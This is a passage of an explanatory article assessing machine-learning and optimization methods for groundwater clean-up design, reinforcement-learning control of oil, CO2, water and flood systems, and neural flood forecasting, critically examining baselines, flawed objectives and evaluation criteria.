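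Utah State used simulated annealing and a plain genetic algorithm on the same problem, but Minsker and colleagues don't give separate scores for the resulting designs. They credit surrogates in general, both networks and simpler formulas, with making more effective solutions possible at Blaine. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a network was better than a quadratic formula. The trial is good evidence that searching thousands of designs beats trying dozens by hand, but weak evidence about neural networks.

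### Was the contest fair?

The test was fairer than most comparisons of this kind in several ways. The teams had the same models, prices, constraints and deadlines, and could check their designs with the same program. The organizers also brought in Barbara Minsker, later a co-author of the adaptive network method described above, to interpret the results. Peralta, Zheng and two GeoTrans staff are among her co-authors on the final report, so it isn't an independent review, but another team could recalculate the main numerical results.

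GeoTrans was a capable opponent. Rob Greenwald, the senior of its two modellers at Umatilla, had written MODMAN, an optimization program that Alabama's report lists among the practical tools in the field. GeoTrans had also helped to write the problems, so it knew them before the test began. But it was the only control. Another consultancy might have thought of shutting the RDX well, or done worse than GeoTrans. Using nine problems does not make up for this, because GeoTrans worked on all of them.

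GeoTrans also had less money. It spent between $30,000 and $32,000 per site on solving the problems. Utah State spent $52,000 to $56,000 and Alabama $60,000 to $76,000, although ESTCP thinks some of this went into improving their software. Across the three sites, GeoTrans's budget was 48% of Alabama's and 58% of Utah State's.

A larger budget might have helped GeoTrans, but probably not enough to close the gap. On the first Umatilla problem, GeoTrans found its best design on run 28 and made 11 more runs without improving on it. Its designs from runs 2 to 4 were within about 10% of the best. On the second problem the last run was the best, so more runs might have found a better design. Each run took a ten-minute simulation and about four and a half hours of staff time, which GeoTrans priced at about $340. Twice the budget would have paid for perhaps 80 runs instead of 40, far fewer than the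 thousands an automated search can make. Equal budgets would have made the contest fairer, but working by hand would still have been at a disadvantage because each attempt is so expensive.

ESTCP estimates that a search costs at most $40,000 more than trial and error, which is much less than the predicted savings of hundreds of thousands of dollars at Umatilla and millions at Blaine. It also estimates that the government could save $160 million, assuming that a tenth of 700 clean-up systems would benefit and that each would save 20%. The 20% figure comes from this one trial, so the total is only a rough guess.

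A harder problem is that the judges scored every design in the model the teams had used to develop it. A search that tries thousands of designs has more chances than an engineer to find one that scores too well because of the model's errors, as can also happen with a surrogate. Under the same simplified assumptions as before, which probably overstate the difference, the largest error in a design's favor would be about 3.7 standard deviations among 5,000 designs and 2.2 among 40. The winning designs may still work better in the ground, but their advantage is probably smaller than the difference in scores.

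### Good answers to badly written problems

At Tooele, the problems themselves were flawed. The first required TCE to stay at or below 5 parts per billion along part of the site's boundary after three years. A team could meet this limit by pumping polluted water out or by injecting clean water near the boundary. An injection well cost $84,000 less to build than an extraction well. It also cost nothing to run under the formula, whereas an extraction well cost $34,500 a year. Alabama's design added four injection wells and no extraction wells, and won with a cost of $12.67 million.

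Utah State had ruled out injecting water inside the plume near the boundary, because doing so without pumping could spread the plume's leading edge. Its design used three new extraction wells and cost $14.14 million. At least part of the $1.47 million difference in cost between the two teams' designs may therefore come from this precaution rather than from a better search by Alabama.

The second problem added limits along two lines inside the site. All the teams found that they could meet these limits only by injecting water just upstream of the lines. According to Minsker and colleagues, the best solution to the problem as written could let the pollution escape around the lines, to the northeast and the west. The objective function did not penalize this and no constraint forbade it, so a design could score well even if it spread pollution there.

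Utah State noticed this flaw and added a constraint to stop the pollution from moving around the western side. Its design at the deadline cost $17.1 million. Two weeks later, still without knowing its rivals' results, the team had reduced the cost to $15.73 million. That is less than GeoTrans's $16.32 million for the easier problem, but the organizers left Utah State out of the official comparison because it had solved a different problem.

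GeoTrans worked by hand and fell into the same trap by solving the problem as written. But an engineer who watches the plume move in each of 60 designs has some chance of noticing the leak, while a program that tries 8,000 designs records only what it was programmed to measure. In an ordinary project, the modellers would have called the site and changed the problem. Several said they would have preferred to do that, but the rules of the trial did not allow it.

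The third Tooele problem had no solution because it allowed too few new wells. Each team relaxed that limit and some made other changes, so the results are not strictly comparable. GeoTrans did much better on this problem, with a design costing $18.6 million, the same as Alabama's cheapest. Utah State got the cost down to $17.9 million with extra restrictions on where pollution could go, but again did so after the deadline.

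Some of the largest percentages in the table also come from questionable objectives:

- **Umatilla 3.** The 50% improvement amounts to 190 grams of explosives, in an aquifer that every team's design had cleaned to the required level within seven years. GeoTrans had found a design that left 0.33 kilograms instead of 0.38, but recommended the other one because the better score needed two extra wells in places that made no practical sense.
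- **Blaine 3.** The score counted the pumping rate but not the cost of wells. Utah State used all 25 wells that the rules allowed, while GeoTrans used seven. At the site's price of $400,000 each, the 18 extra wells would cost $7.2 million, so the 26% reduction in pumping is not a 26% saving in money.

### How much error could the winning design survive?

A design that barely meets its limits is vulnerable to errors in the process-based model as well as in a surrogate. ESTCP acknowledges this and did not test how well the winning designs would tolerate such errors. Utah State ran a limited test at Umatilla. Its search had found hundreds of pairs of locations for the two new wells at virtually the same cost, and the team chose among them by considering which would still work if the ground differed from the model.

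Hydraulic conductivity, which measures how easily water passes through the ground, matters most here. The $1.66 million strategy needs very permeable ground, because the RDX has to travel across to the TNT wells within four years. Utah State found that its designs could tolerate errors in conductivity of about 10 to 15%. With larger errors the strategy might fail, and Minsker and colleagues write that further analysis is needed to tell whether the clean-up would just take longer or the wells would no longer contain the plume.

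This is a narrow margin. Apart from one very low value, the Umatilla model assigns zones of the upper aquifer conductivities between 600 and 4,932 feet a day, and each value is at least 15% higher than the one below it. If the modellers had placed a zone one step too high or too low, the error there could be as large as the whole margin. Minsker and colleagues describe the modelled values as quite high and possibly uncertain.

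If delay were the only consequence, the design could still be a good choice. By the trial's cost formula, a fifth year would raise its cost from $1.66 million to about $2.0 million, and a sixth to about $2.2 million, roughly level with GeoTrans's $2.23 million. But this assumes that GeoTrans's design would stay on schedule in the same ground, which GeoTrans did not test. The searches clearly did better in the model, but nobody knows which design would lose more performance in the field.

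### What the sites did with the results

None of the three sites immediately adopted a complete winning design. All chose first to improve their groundwater models or map the pollution more accurately. By the time the trial ended, some of the models and goals had changed, which made the designs less relevant. Umatilla stopped using one infiltration basin, as the university teams had recommended, and looked for money to update its model. Blaine's managers considered the results while preparing their clean-up plan. Tooele was told to study a two-year shutdown of its pumps, and postponed changes.

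An earlier project by the same university groups provides the best evidence of a search leading to construction. In 1999 and 2000, each group redesigned the wells for a TCE plume more than three miles long at the Massachusetts Military Reservation. Alabama's design needed one new well at the edge of the plume instead of four, and it removed about 3.5% more TCE than the trial-and-error design for the same amount of pumping. The estimated saving was $2.4 million. The site used parts of Alabama's design.

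Utah State's design was predicted to remove about 6% more TCE over 30 years, with slightly less pumping and $540,000 less in construction costs. The site built it with small changes, and ESTCP reports that it was working as expected. The predicted percentages are much smaller than the 20% that ESTCP considers typical. The descriptions of both designs mention simulation and optimization, but no neural network.

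## What happens when a network plans the wells or runs the gates itself?

A control policy makes decisions itself, basing each one on how the system has responded so far, whereas the networks in the clean-up designs at most supplied scores for a search. Researchers have trained such policies to place oil wells, inject carbon dioxide, fill water tanks and open flood gates. In simulation, the policies usually outperform simple rules, sometimes by a wide margin. Simple rules are a weak baseline, though, and in at least one case the cheapest policy was also among the least safe.

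### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the simulator returns a number, the reward, after each decision, and the algorithm chooses the network's weights θ to

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over random outcomes and the situations in which the policy may be used. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the formula adds up the rewards from all the steps, a policy can learn to take a loss now, such as the cost of a well, for a larger gain later, such as fifteen years of production from it.

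In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Field Development Optimization in Subsurface Two-phase Flow*, Nasir, He and colleagues (2021) at Chevron and Stanford University used this method to plan new oil fields. They trained a network to output a probability for each possible action and an estimate of the total reward still to come. During training, the program draws actions at random according to these probabilities, so it sometimes tries unlikely ones. If an action earns more reward than the network estimated, the algorithm makes that action more likely next time.

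One lucky result could push the policy too far. The team therefore used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits each change. Its main term is the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the amount by which the action beat the estimate, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a successful action had a probability of 10%. The algorithm then gains nothing by raising the probability above 12% in that round.

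### Drilling one well at a time

Every training case is an invented oil field. The computer draws the geology, the oil price, the drilling costs and the operating limits at random from set ranges, and divides the field into 50 by 50 blocks, each 500 to 700 feet wide. Planning then goes in stages:

1. The network receives 17 maps of the field, or 42,500 numbers. They include the pressure, the share of water in the rock, how easily fluid passes between blocks, and the existing wells. A single number, such as the cost of a well relative to the oil price, becomes a map with the same value everywhere.
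2. The network decides whether to drill at all.
3. If it drills, it picks one of the 2,500 blocks. The program sets the probability to zero for blocks outside the field or too close to another well.
4. The simulator adds the well, calculates the flow until the next stage, 90 to 240 days later, and returns the reward and a new set of maps.

An earlier version treated "don't drill" as one more option alongside the locations. An untrained network then almost always drilled, and took a long time to learn when to stop. Splitting the choice into two decisions, whether to drill and where, cut the time for the first 100,000 simulations from 11.8 hours to 7.6, because fields with fewer wells are quicker to simulate.

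The reward is the net present value that each stage adds, meaning income minus costs, with later money discounted. Slightly simplified, it is

rₜ = dₜ × [(p − c) × Oₜ − w × Wₜ − C × nₜ]

where dₜ is the discount for that date, p the oil price, c the operating cost per barrel, Oₜ the barrels of oil produced, w the cost of handling a barrel of water, Wₜ the barrels of water, C the cost of a well and nₜ the number of wells drilled, 0 or 1. The money is already discounted, so the team set γ to 1. With oil at $50, operating costs of $10 and a well that costs $300 million, all within the team's ranges, a well has to produce 7.5 million barrels to pay for itself, even before discounting and water costs. At 10,000 barrels a day that takes about two years, so a well drilled near the end of a project would lose money. In the three plans that the team describes in detail, the network drilled all its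 wells early.

Training took about two million simulations on 151 processor cores. The network's plans lost money on average before training and earned more than $2 billion per field afterward. The trained network can plan a new field almost instantly if the field is within the ranges of the training cases.

### What did the drilling agent beat?

Nasir and colleagues tested the network on 150 random fields against four fixed patterns of 4, 5, 9 and 16 evenly spaced wells. Its plans earned more than each pattern in at least 96% of the fields, and more than the best of the four in about 92%. A second network, trained on a model with three layers of rock, beat the best pattern in about 88% of cases. The team ran all the tests in simulation and did not compare the networks with engineers or with a search run separately for each field.

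Some of the wins were easy because the field wasn't worth developing. The network drilled nothing there and scored zero, while the patterns had to drill and often lost money. A human planner could also have chosen not to drill. The team also chose the best version of the two-dimensional network by its average score on the same 150 fields, which probably makes the 92% slightly too high.

The trained network is fast, but training it took two million simulations. If an ordinary search needs 2,000 simulations per field, that is enough to search 1,000 fields separately. Training a network makes sense for a company that plans very many fields, or that wants to replan one field under many assumptions about prices and geology. For a single field with settled assumptions, a search takes far less computation.

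The resulting plans would look sensible to any reservoir engineer. The network put its wells in productive, oil-rich parts of the field and spaced them well apart. But its maps showed the true pressure, water content and permeability of every block, which no engineer has. For a real field, such maps are largely guesswork between a few wells. The team left planning under geological uncertainty for later work.

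### Storing carbon dioxide with few measurements

More recent research deals with this lack of information directly. Fotias and Gaganis (2026), in *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation*, trained policies to run a simulated site that stores carbon dioxide permanently in deep porous rock. Three wells inject the gas, and eight pump out brine to keep the pressure down. The policy sets the rates of all eleven wells every two years for 40 years.

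The reward increases with the amount of carbon dioxide that stays underground. It includes deductions for the cost of treating brine and for gas that comes back up through the brine wells, and a small bonus when the storage rate stays within a target range.

The policies differed in the data they received. One got the pressure and gas content of the whole reservoir, more than 156,000 numbers that only a simulator can provide. Another got 270 measurements, taken at the wells during the previous two years. Relying on these measurements alone is a severe handicap, because quite different conditions underground can produce the same readings, depending on what the operators did earlier. A third kind of policy therefore also received readings from earlier periods, and it performed nearly as well as the one with data on the whole reservoir.

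This finding matters more in practice than a win over fixed patterns, because operators have well readings. The team also tested the policies on a simulated reservoir held out of training. However, the finding comes from comparing learned policies with one another, not with human operators.

Fotias and Gaganis then simulated a failed injection well, a leak, and barriers that divided the reservoir into compartments. For the same number of full-simulator runs, retraining worked better with the help of a learned model of the reservoir than with the full simulator alone. In each case the researchers told the program what had gone wrong, so it didn't have to detect the failure.

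In the leak scenario, the reward penalized any gas in the leakage zone, but in the others it penalized that gas only if it came up through a well. This is harmless if the site has no leak, but it is the same kind of gap as at Tooele, where a design could score well and still spread pollution.

### Cheap energy and a risky tank

Many tall buildings keep water in rooftop tanks. A controller can save money by pumping when electricity is cheap, but the tank also holds the reserve for fighting fires. In *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated buildings 75 metres high with 80 cubic metres of storage. A small neural network set how much to pump each hour.

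The researchers trained the network to keep down a weighted sum of energy cost, carbon emissions and the tank's distance from half full, averaged over the training data. An average can hide a few very bad days. They therefore scored safety separately, with an hourly risk of

r = a(x − 40)² + b(energy used)²

where x is the water in the tank in cubic metres and a and b are weights. The second term discourages sudden heavy loads on the power supply. They added up the risk over each 24-hour period and reported the worst ratio to a benchmark.

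The trusted controller in the table is a standard algorithm that does not learn from past data and is designed only to keep the risk low. For the last two columns, the researchers added random noise to water demand to make it less predictable.

| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk ratio | Cost, noisy demand | Worst risk ratio, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | $6,516 | 11.00 |
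| Reinforcement learning with a limit on average risk | $6,584 | 4.60 | $6,854 | 7.68 |
| Network with a loose safety limit | $6,690 | 3.40 | $6,798 | 5.68 |
| Network with a tight safety limit | $6,872 | 2.76 | $6,901 | 4.36 |
| Trusted controller | $7,344 | 2.04 | $7,610 | 4.09 |

The network alone spent 16% less on energy than the trusted controller, but its worst risk ratio was three times as high. The ratio's exact meaning is unclear, because Yang and colleagues define it relative to the trusted controller, whose own ratio should then be exactly 1 but is 2.04. The ranking of the controllers is still informative. Limiting the average risk helped only a little, since the average can stay within the limit despite a few very bad days.

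### Tying the network to a trusted controller

The two safety limits in the table work differently. At every hour h, the total risk so far has to satisfy

R(h) ≤ (1 + λ) × R_trusted(h)

where λ is 0.4 for the tight limit and 0.8 for the loose one. The program keeps track of a virtual tank, run by the trusted controller with the same water demand. If the network's choice stays within the allowance, the pumps follow it. Otherwise the program replaces it with the nearest choice that does, or with a mixture of the network's choice and the trusted controller's.

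A fixed mixture, say half network and half trusted controller, would be simpler, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, because a bad enough output from the network would still be dangerous at half weight.

Even the hourly limit can become impossible to meet without a further precaution. Suppose the trusted controller has built up a risk of 100 and the network 140, exactly the tight limit. If the virtual tank is now at its ideal level and the real one is nearly empty, the next hour may add almost nothing to the controller's total and a lot to the network's. No choice of pumping would then meet the limit. The program therefore holds back part of the allowance, and holds back more as the difference between the two tanks' levels grows. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the tank and the risk formula, some permitted choice then always exists.

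In the tests the method never broke its limit, but it saved less energy than the network did alone. It kept about 40% of the network's savings under the tight limit and about 56% under the loose one.

The guarantee covers a score that only approximates safety. Under the formula, a tank holding 70 cubic metres is as risky as one holding 10, because both are 30 away from the target, but only the second has too little water for a fire. Yang and colleagues note that their method also works with a heavier penalty for low levels, which seems the better choice for a real building. The guarantee is also relative to the trusted controller's performance, so when noisy demand doubled that controller's worst ratio, the network's allowance grew too.

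The savings are uncertain because the data for the 20 test buildings are variations on water records from two student halls, with consumption multiplied by ten to represent high-rises.

*Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler restraint, for plants that store electricity by pumping water uphill. A conventional controller works out the commands, and the learned policy may only add a correction of limited size:

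command = conventional command + correction, with |correction| ≤ limit

The main correction is to the pump's speed. A smaller, optional one adjusts the guide vanes, which regulate the flow. Since the conventional controller has no learned parts, engineers can audit and certify it more easily. They would still have to show that the plant stays safe with every correction within the limit, but this is a much smaller problem than predicting everything a network might do.

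### Dams and flood gates

The simulated dam in *Gym4ReaL* shows how much a trained policy's apparent success depends on the rules it is compared with. Over 13 simulated years, the policy beat four rules: releasing a random amount of water, releasing the maximum, releasing a constant average amount, and following recent demand. None of these rules depends on how full the reservoir is, so none can release extra water when the reservoir is about to overflow.

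The policy receives the water level, the average of past demand and the date, but no forecast of rain or inflow. The data behind the environment include decisions by human experts, which the developers offer to researchers who want to train a network to imitate those experts. The published comparison doesn't use these decisions as a baseline. Replaying the experts' releases in the same simulator would have been a far more informative comparison than a random policy.

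*Gym4ReaL* also simulates a town water network, where a policy chooses which pumps to run. Over 20 test episodes, the trained policy met demand more reliably than all four alternatives, including the network's default control rules, which respond to tank levels. The default rules make this a more serious comparison, but *Gym4ReaL* warns that good scores in its simulations don't guarantee the same performance in real use.

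Flood gates are a harder problem, because opening them at the wrong time can make things worse. In *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems*, a doctoral thesis at Florida International University, Shi (2025) studied canals that drain into the sea near Miami. Operators can lower the water before a storm by opening gates and running pumps, but at high tide open gates may let seawater flow back up the canals.

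Shi used two networks. Shi trained the first on hourly records to predict water levels from rain, tides, gates and pumps. Its average error was 0.04 feet, about half an inch, compared with 0.17 feet for HEC-RAS, a widely used process-based model of rivers. Shi then fixed the first network's weights and trained a second to propose gate and pump schedules for the next 24 hours. The second network's loss was high whenever the first predicted a level above 3.5 feet, which counts as a flood, or below zero, which counts as wasted water.

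The algorithm uses the first network to calculate directly how a small change in each gate would change the predicted level. This isn't reinforcement learning, because the second network doesn't learn by trying out actions.

In the last fifth of an 11-year record, the water at one station was above flood level for 96 hours and below the lower limit for 1,346 hours. The second network's schedules were predicted to cut these times to 22 and 299 hours. A genetic algorithm that used the same predictions cut them only to 86 and 454 hours, and would have needed an estimated 30 hours of computing, while the network took about five seconds.

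The historical figure of 96 hours reflects how people operated the gates, which makes it a better baseline than a random rule. But the 96 hours were measured, while the 22 are one network's prediction of what would follow from another network's schedule. The second network learned to produce schedules for which the first predicts little flooding, so it may have found some whose flooding the first underestimates, just as a search can exploit a surrogate's errors. The first network was very accurate for the gate settings in the record, where it predicted 100 flood hours instead of 96, but that is weaker evidence of its accuracy for schedules nobody has tried. A run of HEC-RAS took 45 minutes, so checking the final schedules in a process-based model would probably have been practical.

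The schedules also assume that the next day's rain and tides are known. This is nearly true for tides, but Florida thunderstorms are much harder to predict.

Shi had not tried the system in real operation. One obstacle is that staff need around six hours to respond to a change in gate settings, while the network can output a different setting every hour. Shi proposes holding each setting constant for six hours and keeping the total opening the same, but did not test this. It might reduce the benefit. The schedule worked because of its timing, and the network tended to open a gate at low tide. The tide on this coast takes about six hours to go from high to low, so with a six-hour average the gate could also be open when the tide is higher.

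### Pumps that start before the rain

In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), a team in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, added a language model to the control system for a simulated sewer network. They modeled the sewers of Chaohu, a city in eastern China where rainwater and sewage share the same pipes. In heavy rain the pipes overflow into the streets or open water. Seven pumps at two stations switch on when their storage tanks reach a set level, by which time it may have been raining for a while.

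The new system looks for official weather warnings every ten minutes. A language model turns them into data, and another combines this data with rainfall, readings from 13 places in the sewers and written advice from experienced operators. It then recommends which pumps to run. A final check normally holds the recommendation until an hour before the forecast rain, and the system then adopts it only if the rain is increasing or the tanks are already filling.

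The paper is unclear about the role of neural control in this system. According to its instructions, the language model corrects the pump settings of a controller trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. It may switch on pumps that the controller left off, but may not switch any off. But the main text describes no such controller and names the ordinary water-level rules as the fallback. It also gives no separate result for the learned controller, so the comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

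Across ten real rain events replayed in a calibrated process-based model, the system reduced flooding and overflow by 69.1 to 90.6% compared with the water-level rules. The total volume for all ten events fell from about 1.17 million cubic metres under the rules to 264,000 under the system.

Tian and colleagues also tried model predictive control, which simulates the next half hour, searches for the best pump settings, applies them for ten minutes and starts again. It did better in all ten events, with a total of 172,000 cubic metres. But it was given perfect rain forecasts and the water level everywhere in the sewers, and it took over 1,000 seconds to make each decision, although a new one was due every 600. A city couldn't run such a system, so its results serve only as a reference point. They aren't an upper limit, because a controller that looks more than half an hour ahead might do better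 still.

The weak baseline probably explains much of the improvement. Its water-level rules cannot respond to rain before it falls, while the new system pumps the tanks out in advance. Replacing the language model with three others made no statistically detectable difference, which suggests that the warnings and written instructions matter more than the particular model. The comparison didn't include a simple rule that starts the pumps an hour before forecast rain, which would have tested that idea.

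The model's instructions also favor running pumps when safety and cost conflict, and the score leaves out electricity and wear. Some of the reduction may therefore come from pumping more rather than from controlling the pumps better. Replacing words in the instructions with synonyms also shifted the results, by about 5% for the steadiest of the four models.

Tian and colleagues argue that advanced control has spread slowly in real sewers because sensors are sparse and computing power is limited, and they present free weather warnings as a way around both problems. The Chaohu pumps still follow the water-level rules.

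## Do neural networks forecast floods better than hydrologists?

In most published tests, neural networks predict river flow more accurately than process-based models. But hydrologists usually correct a model's output before they issue a forecast, and two recent comparisons between networks and working forecasters had different results.

Emergency managers order evacuations based on flood forecasts, and dam operators may release stored water, which leaves farmers short if the flood never comes. People stay in houses that flood if forecasts are often too low, and they learn to ignore warnings if forecasts are often too high.

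### A memory that can act like snow

Snow that falls in December may reach the river in April, so a flood model needs a long memory. An LSTM carries one from each time step to the next. At step t it receives the weather xₜ and its own previous output hₜ₋₁, and computes

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

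cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

W, U and b are weights learned in training. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory c stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new information g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network can use. A final layer turns h into a predicted river flow.

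In this invented example, a single memory cell behaves like a snowpack. The gate values are rounded, since σ never quite reaches 0 or 1.

| Day | Weather | f | i × g | Memory c | o | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Snow | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cold and dry | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Thaw | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 5 | Thaw | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

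Training can produce a memory cell whose value rises while it snows, stays steady in the cold and falls in the thaw. Nobody programs this behaviour, which the network learns because it helps to predict the spring flow.

Unlike a real snowpack, though, the cell doesn't have to account for its water. On day 4 it puts out 1.2 units for every unit it loses, and on day 5 it puts out 1.3. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*, tried a stricter kind of cell, in which

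Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + Uₜ − Oₜ − Lₜ

X is the stored water, U is the rain or snow coming in, O is the flow into the river, and L is other losses such as evaporation. On 513 river basins in the United States, models built from such cells performed about as well as LSTMs. A forecaster may therefore be able to get accurate predictions from a model that also keeps a correct water balance.

### How to score a forecast

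Hydrologists usually report the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that always gives the river's average flow scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

Suppose a river carries 10, 10, 50 and 10 cubic metres per second on four days. The mean is 20, and the squared differences from it add up to 1,200. A forecast of 10, 10, 40 and 10 has a squared error of 100, so its NSE is 1 − 100/1,200, or 0.92. That is an excellent score, but if the river floods at 45, the forecast misses the flood. Another forecast, of 10, 10, 10 and 50, predicts the exact height of the peak but a day late, and it scores −1.67.

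A good NSE is therefore weak evidence that a model gives good flood warnings. To judge warnings, researchers count events. Recall is the share of real floods that the model predicted, and precision is the share of predicted floods that happened. A model can have perfect precision by warning very rarely, so neither number means much without the other.

### Networks against process-based models

Frederik Kratzert and colleagues helped start the current wave of LSTM research with papers in 2018 and 2019. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper that Kratzert co-wrote, describes the early years as a phase of benchmarking against traditional models, particularly on rivers with few or no measurements. One such test, *Rainfall-Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2020), compared hourly predictions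 with those of the US government's National Water Model.

*Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares several models on 14 rivers in the north-central United States. The process-based model was Sac-SMA, which the National Weather Service uses there. The researchers trained the networks on records up to 2009 and tested them mostly on the years 2012 to 2019.

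| Model | Does it use recent river flow? | Mean NSE |
|---|---|---|
| Sac-SMA | No | 0.53 |
| LSTM | No | 0.62 |
| LSTM with recent flow | Yes | 0.73 |
| Factorized Hierarchical Neural Network (FHNN) | Yes | 0.79 |

Sac-SMA and the plain LSTM used the same inputs, rain and temperature, so their scores are the fairest to compare. The LSTM did better on eight rivers, worse on five and equally well on one. Its mean score is higher because of four rivers where Sac-SMA scored below 0.25. On the other ten, Sac-SMA averages 0.68 and the LSTM 0.61. Leaving out Sac-SMA's worst rivers biases the comparison in its favor, but it shows how uneven the LSTM's advantage is.

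Giving the LSTM recent flow readings raised its score by 0.11, slightly more than the gain from replacing Sac-SMA with an LSTM. Forecasters look at river gauges too, so Sac-SMA's score of 0.53 doesn't measure how well the Weather Service forecasts.

The FHNN, developed at the University of Minnesota, uses three LSTMs to process past weather and flow. One works in six-hour steps and the others in longer steps, so the network can track both a passing storm and a winter's snow. A small network combines their outputs into a summary of the basin's current state. A fourth LSTM starts from this summary and uses the weather forecast to predict flow for the next seven days. The design helped most in cold and dry basins, where water can take a long time to reach the river. On a larger US benchmark, the FHNN scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the next-best network.

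Process-based models also help when a river has only a short record. With half a year of measurements, the FHNN scored 0.18. When Ghosh and colleagues first trained it on Sac-SMA's simulations and then on the same half-year, it scored 0.68, well above Sac-SMA's own score. With ten years of measurements, the extra training no longer helped. This could help towns that can afford a gauge for only a year or two, since forecasters often need at least five years of data to calibrate a process-based model.

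### Rare floods and rivers without gauges

Most rivers have no gauge, but neural networks seem well suited to forecasting floods on them because they can learn from thousands of other rivers. In 2024, Google researchers led by Grey Nearing reported that their LSTM could predict extreme floods on ungauged rivers up to five days ahead, with reliability similar to or better than that of same-day predictions from GloFAS, a global process-based system.

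In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reran Google's evaluation on 5,065 rivers with gauges. Holger Maier, who had called the black box a myth, is a co-author. Google had counted a prediction as correct if the predicted and observed flows crossed their flood thresholds within two days of each other. It calculated the threshold for the observed flow from the gauge's record, and the threshold for the predicted flow from the model's own output. A model that underestimated every flood by 30% could get a perfect score, because its threshold would also be 30% lower.

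Li and colleagues instead applied the gauge's threshold to both flows and required them to cross it on the same day. The table shows results for the current day, not days ahead. A 100-year flood is one that a river reaches once a century on average.

| Size of flood | Floods missed (Google's criteria) | Warnings that were wrong (Google's criteria) | Floods missed (stricter criteria) | Warnings that were wrong (stricter criteria) |
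|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The stricter criteria are harsh in some respects. If a flood comes just before midnight and the model predicts it just after, the error counts as both a missed flood and a false alarm. Forecasters can also correct for a model they know runs 30% low. On a river without a gauge, the model's own threshold is the only one they have. Rare floods are hard to test because only about 260 of the rivers had a 100-year flood on record.

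The claim about extreme floods does not hold even under Google's own criteria. The model missed six out of seven 100-year floods, and five out of six of its warnings were wrong. Google's published results had covered only floods up to the 10-year level.

The network still beat GloFAS under both sets of criteria. Li and colleagues consider GloFAS too weak a baseline because it provides broad guidance across borders, while many countries base their warnings on models calibrated to local rivers. The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute has tried Google's model alongside such local models, and Nearing and Cohen write in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that the forecasts were comparable in quality. This is a company's account of a partner's test and gives no scores, but if it is right, a global network can match local models in at least one well-measured country.

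Google has since replaced the model. According to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, Google increased the training data from 5,680 gauges to nearly 16,000 and added weather forecasts from GraphCast, an AI model built by Google DeepMind. Cohen and colleagues tested the new version on 1,223 river basins. Measured by NSE, it extended reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with gauges and one day on rivers without them, compared with the old model's estimate for the current day.

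A reviewer's comments in the public discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) suggest that the new weather data from GraphCast helped very little on rivers without gauges. On rivers with gauges, GraphCast raised the median NSE for the current day from 0.78 to 0.83. But the typical loss in NSE on rivers without gauges also grew, from 0.07 to 0.12. Subtracting the loss from the median gives 0.71 both with and without GraphCast, though this is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly.

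In the same discussion, Oliver Konold pointed out that the paper includes no scores for flood peaks, although the 2024 evaluation had counted floods. GraphCast tends to smooth out extremes, so a higher NSE could go along with underestimated peaks. Konold also cited research on a limit built into LSTMs. Each output h lies between −1 and 1, so if the final layer is a weighted sum, then

predicted flow = b + w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ ≤ b + |w₁| + … + |wₙ|

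Once training has fixed the weights, the prediction cannot exceed this ceiling, however much rain falls. According to the research Konold cited, the ceiling can be lower than the largest flood in the training data.

Kurrant's *Google Expands AI-Based Flood Forecasting to Reach 100 Countries* reports that "virtual gauges", for places without measuring equipment, extend Google's service to over 150 countries. The additional forecasts are therefore for rivers where the model is least accurate and its accuracy is hardest to check. They may still be valuable where there would otherwise be no forecast, provided that the people who receive them know how uncertain they are.

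### Two newer systems

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which does the computing for GloFAS, has developed its own LSTM. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) addresses a common weakness of flood networks. Researchers usually train them on careful reconstructions of past weather, but in use the networks receive weather forecasts, which have their own errors. This kind of difference between the conditions of training and use is called distribution shift.

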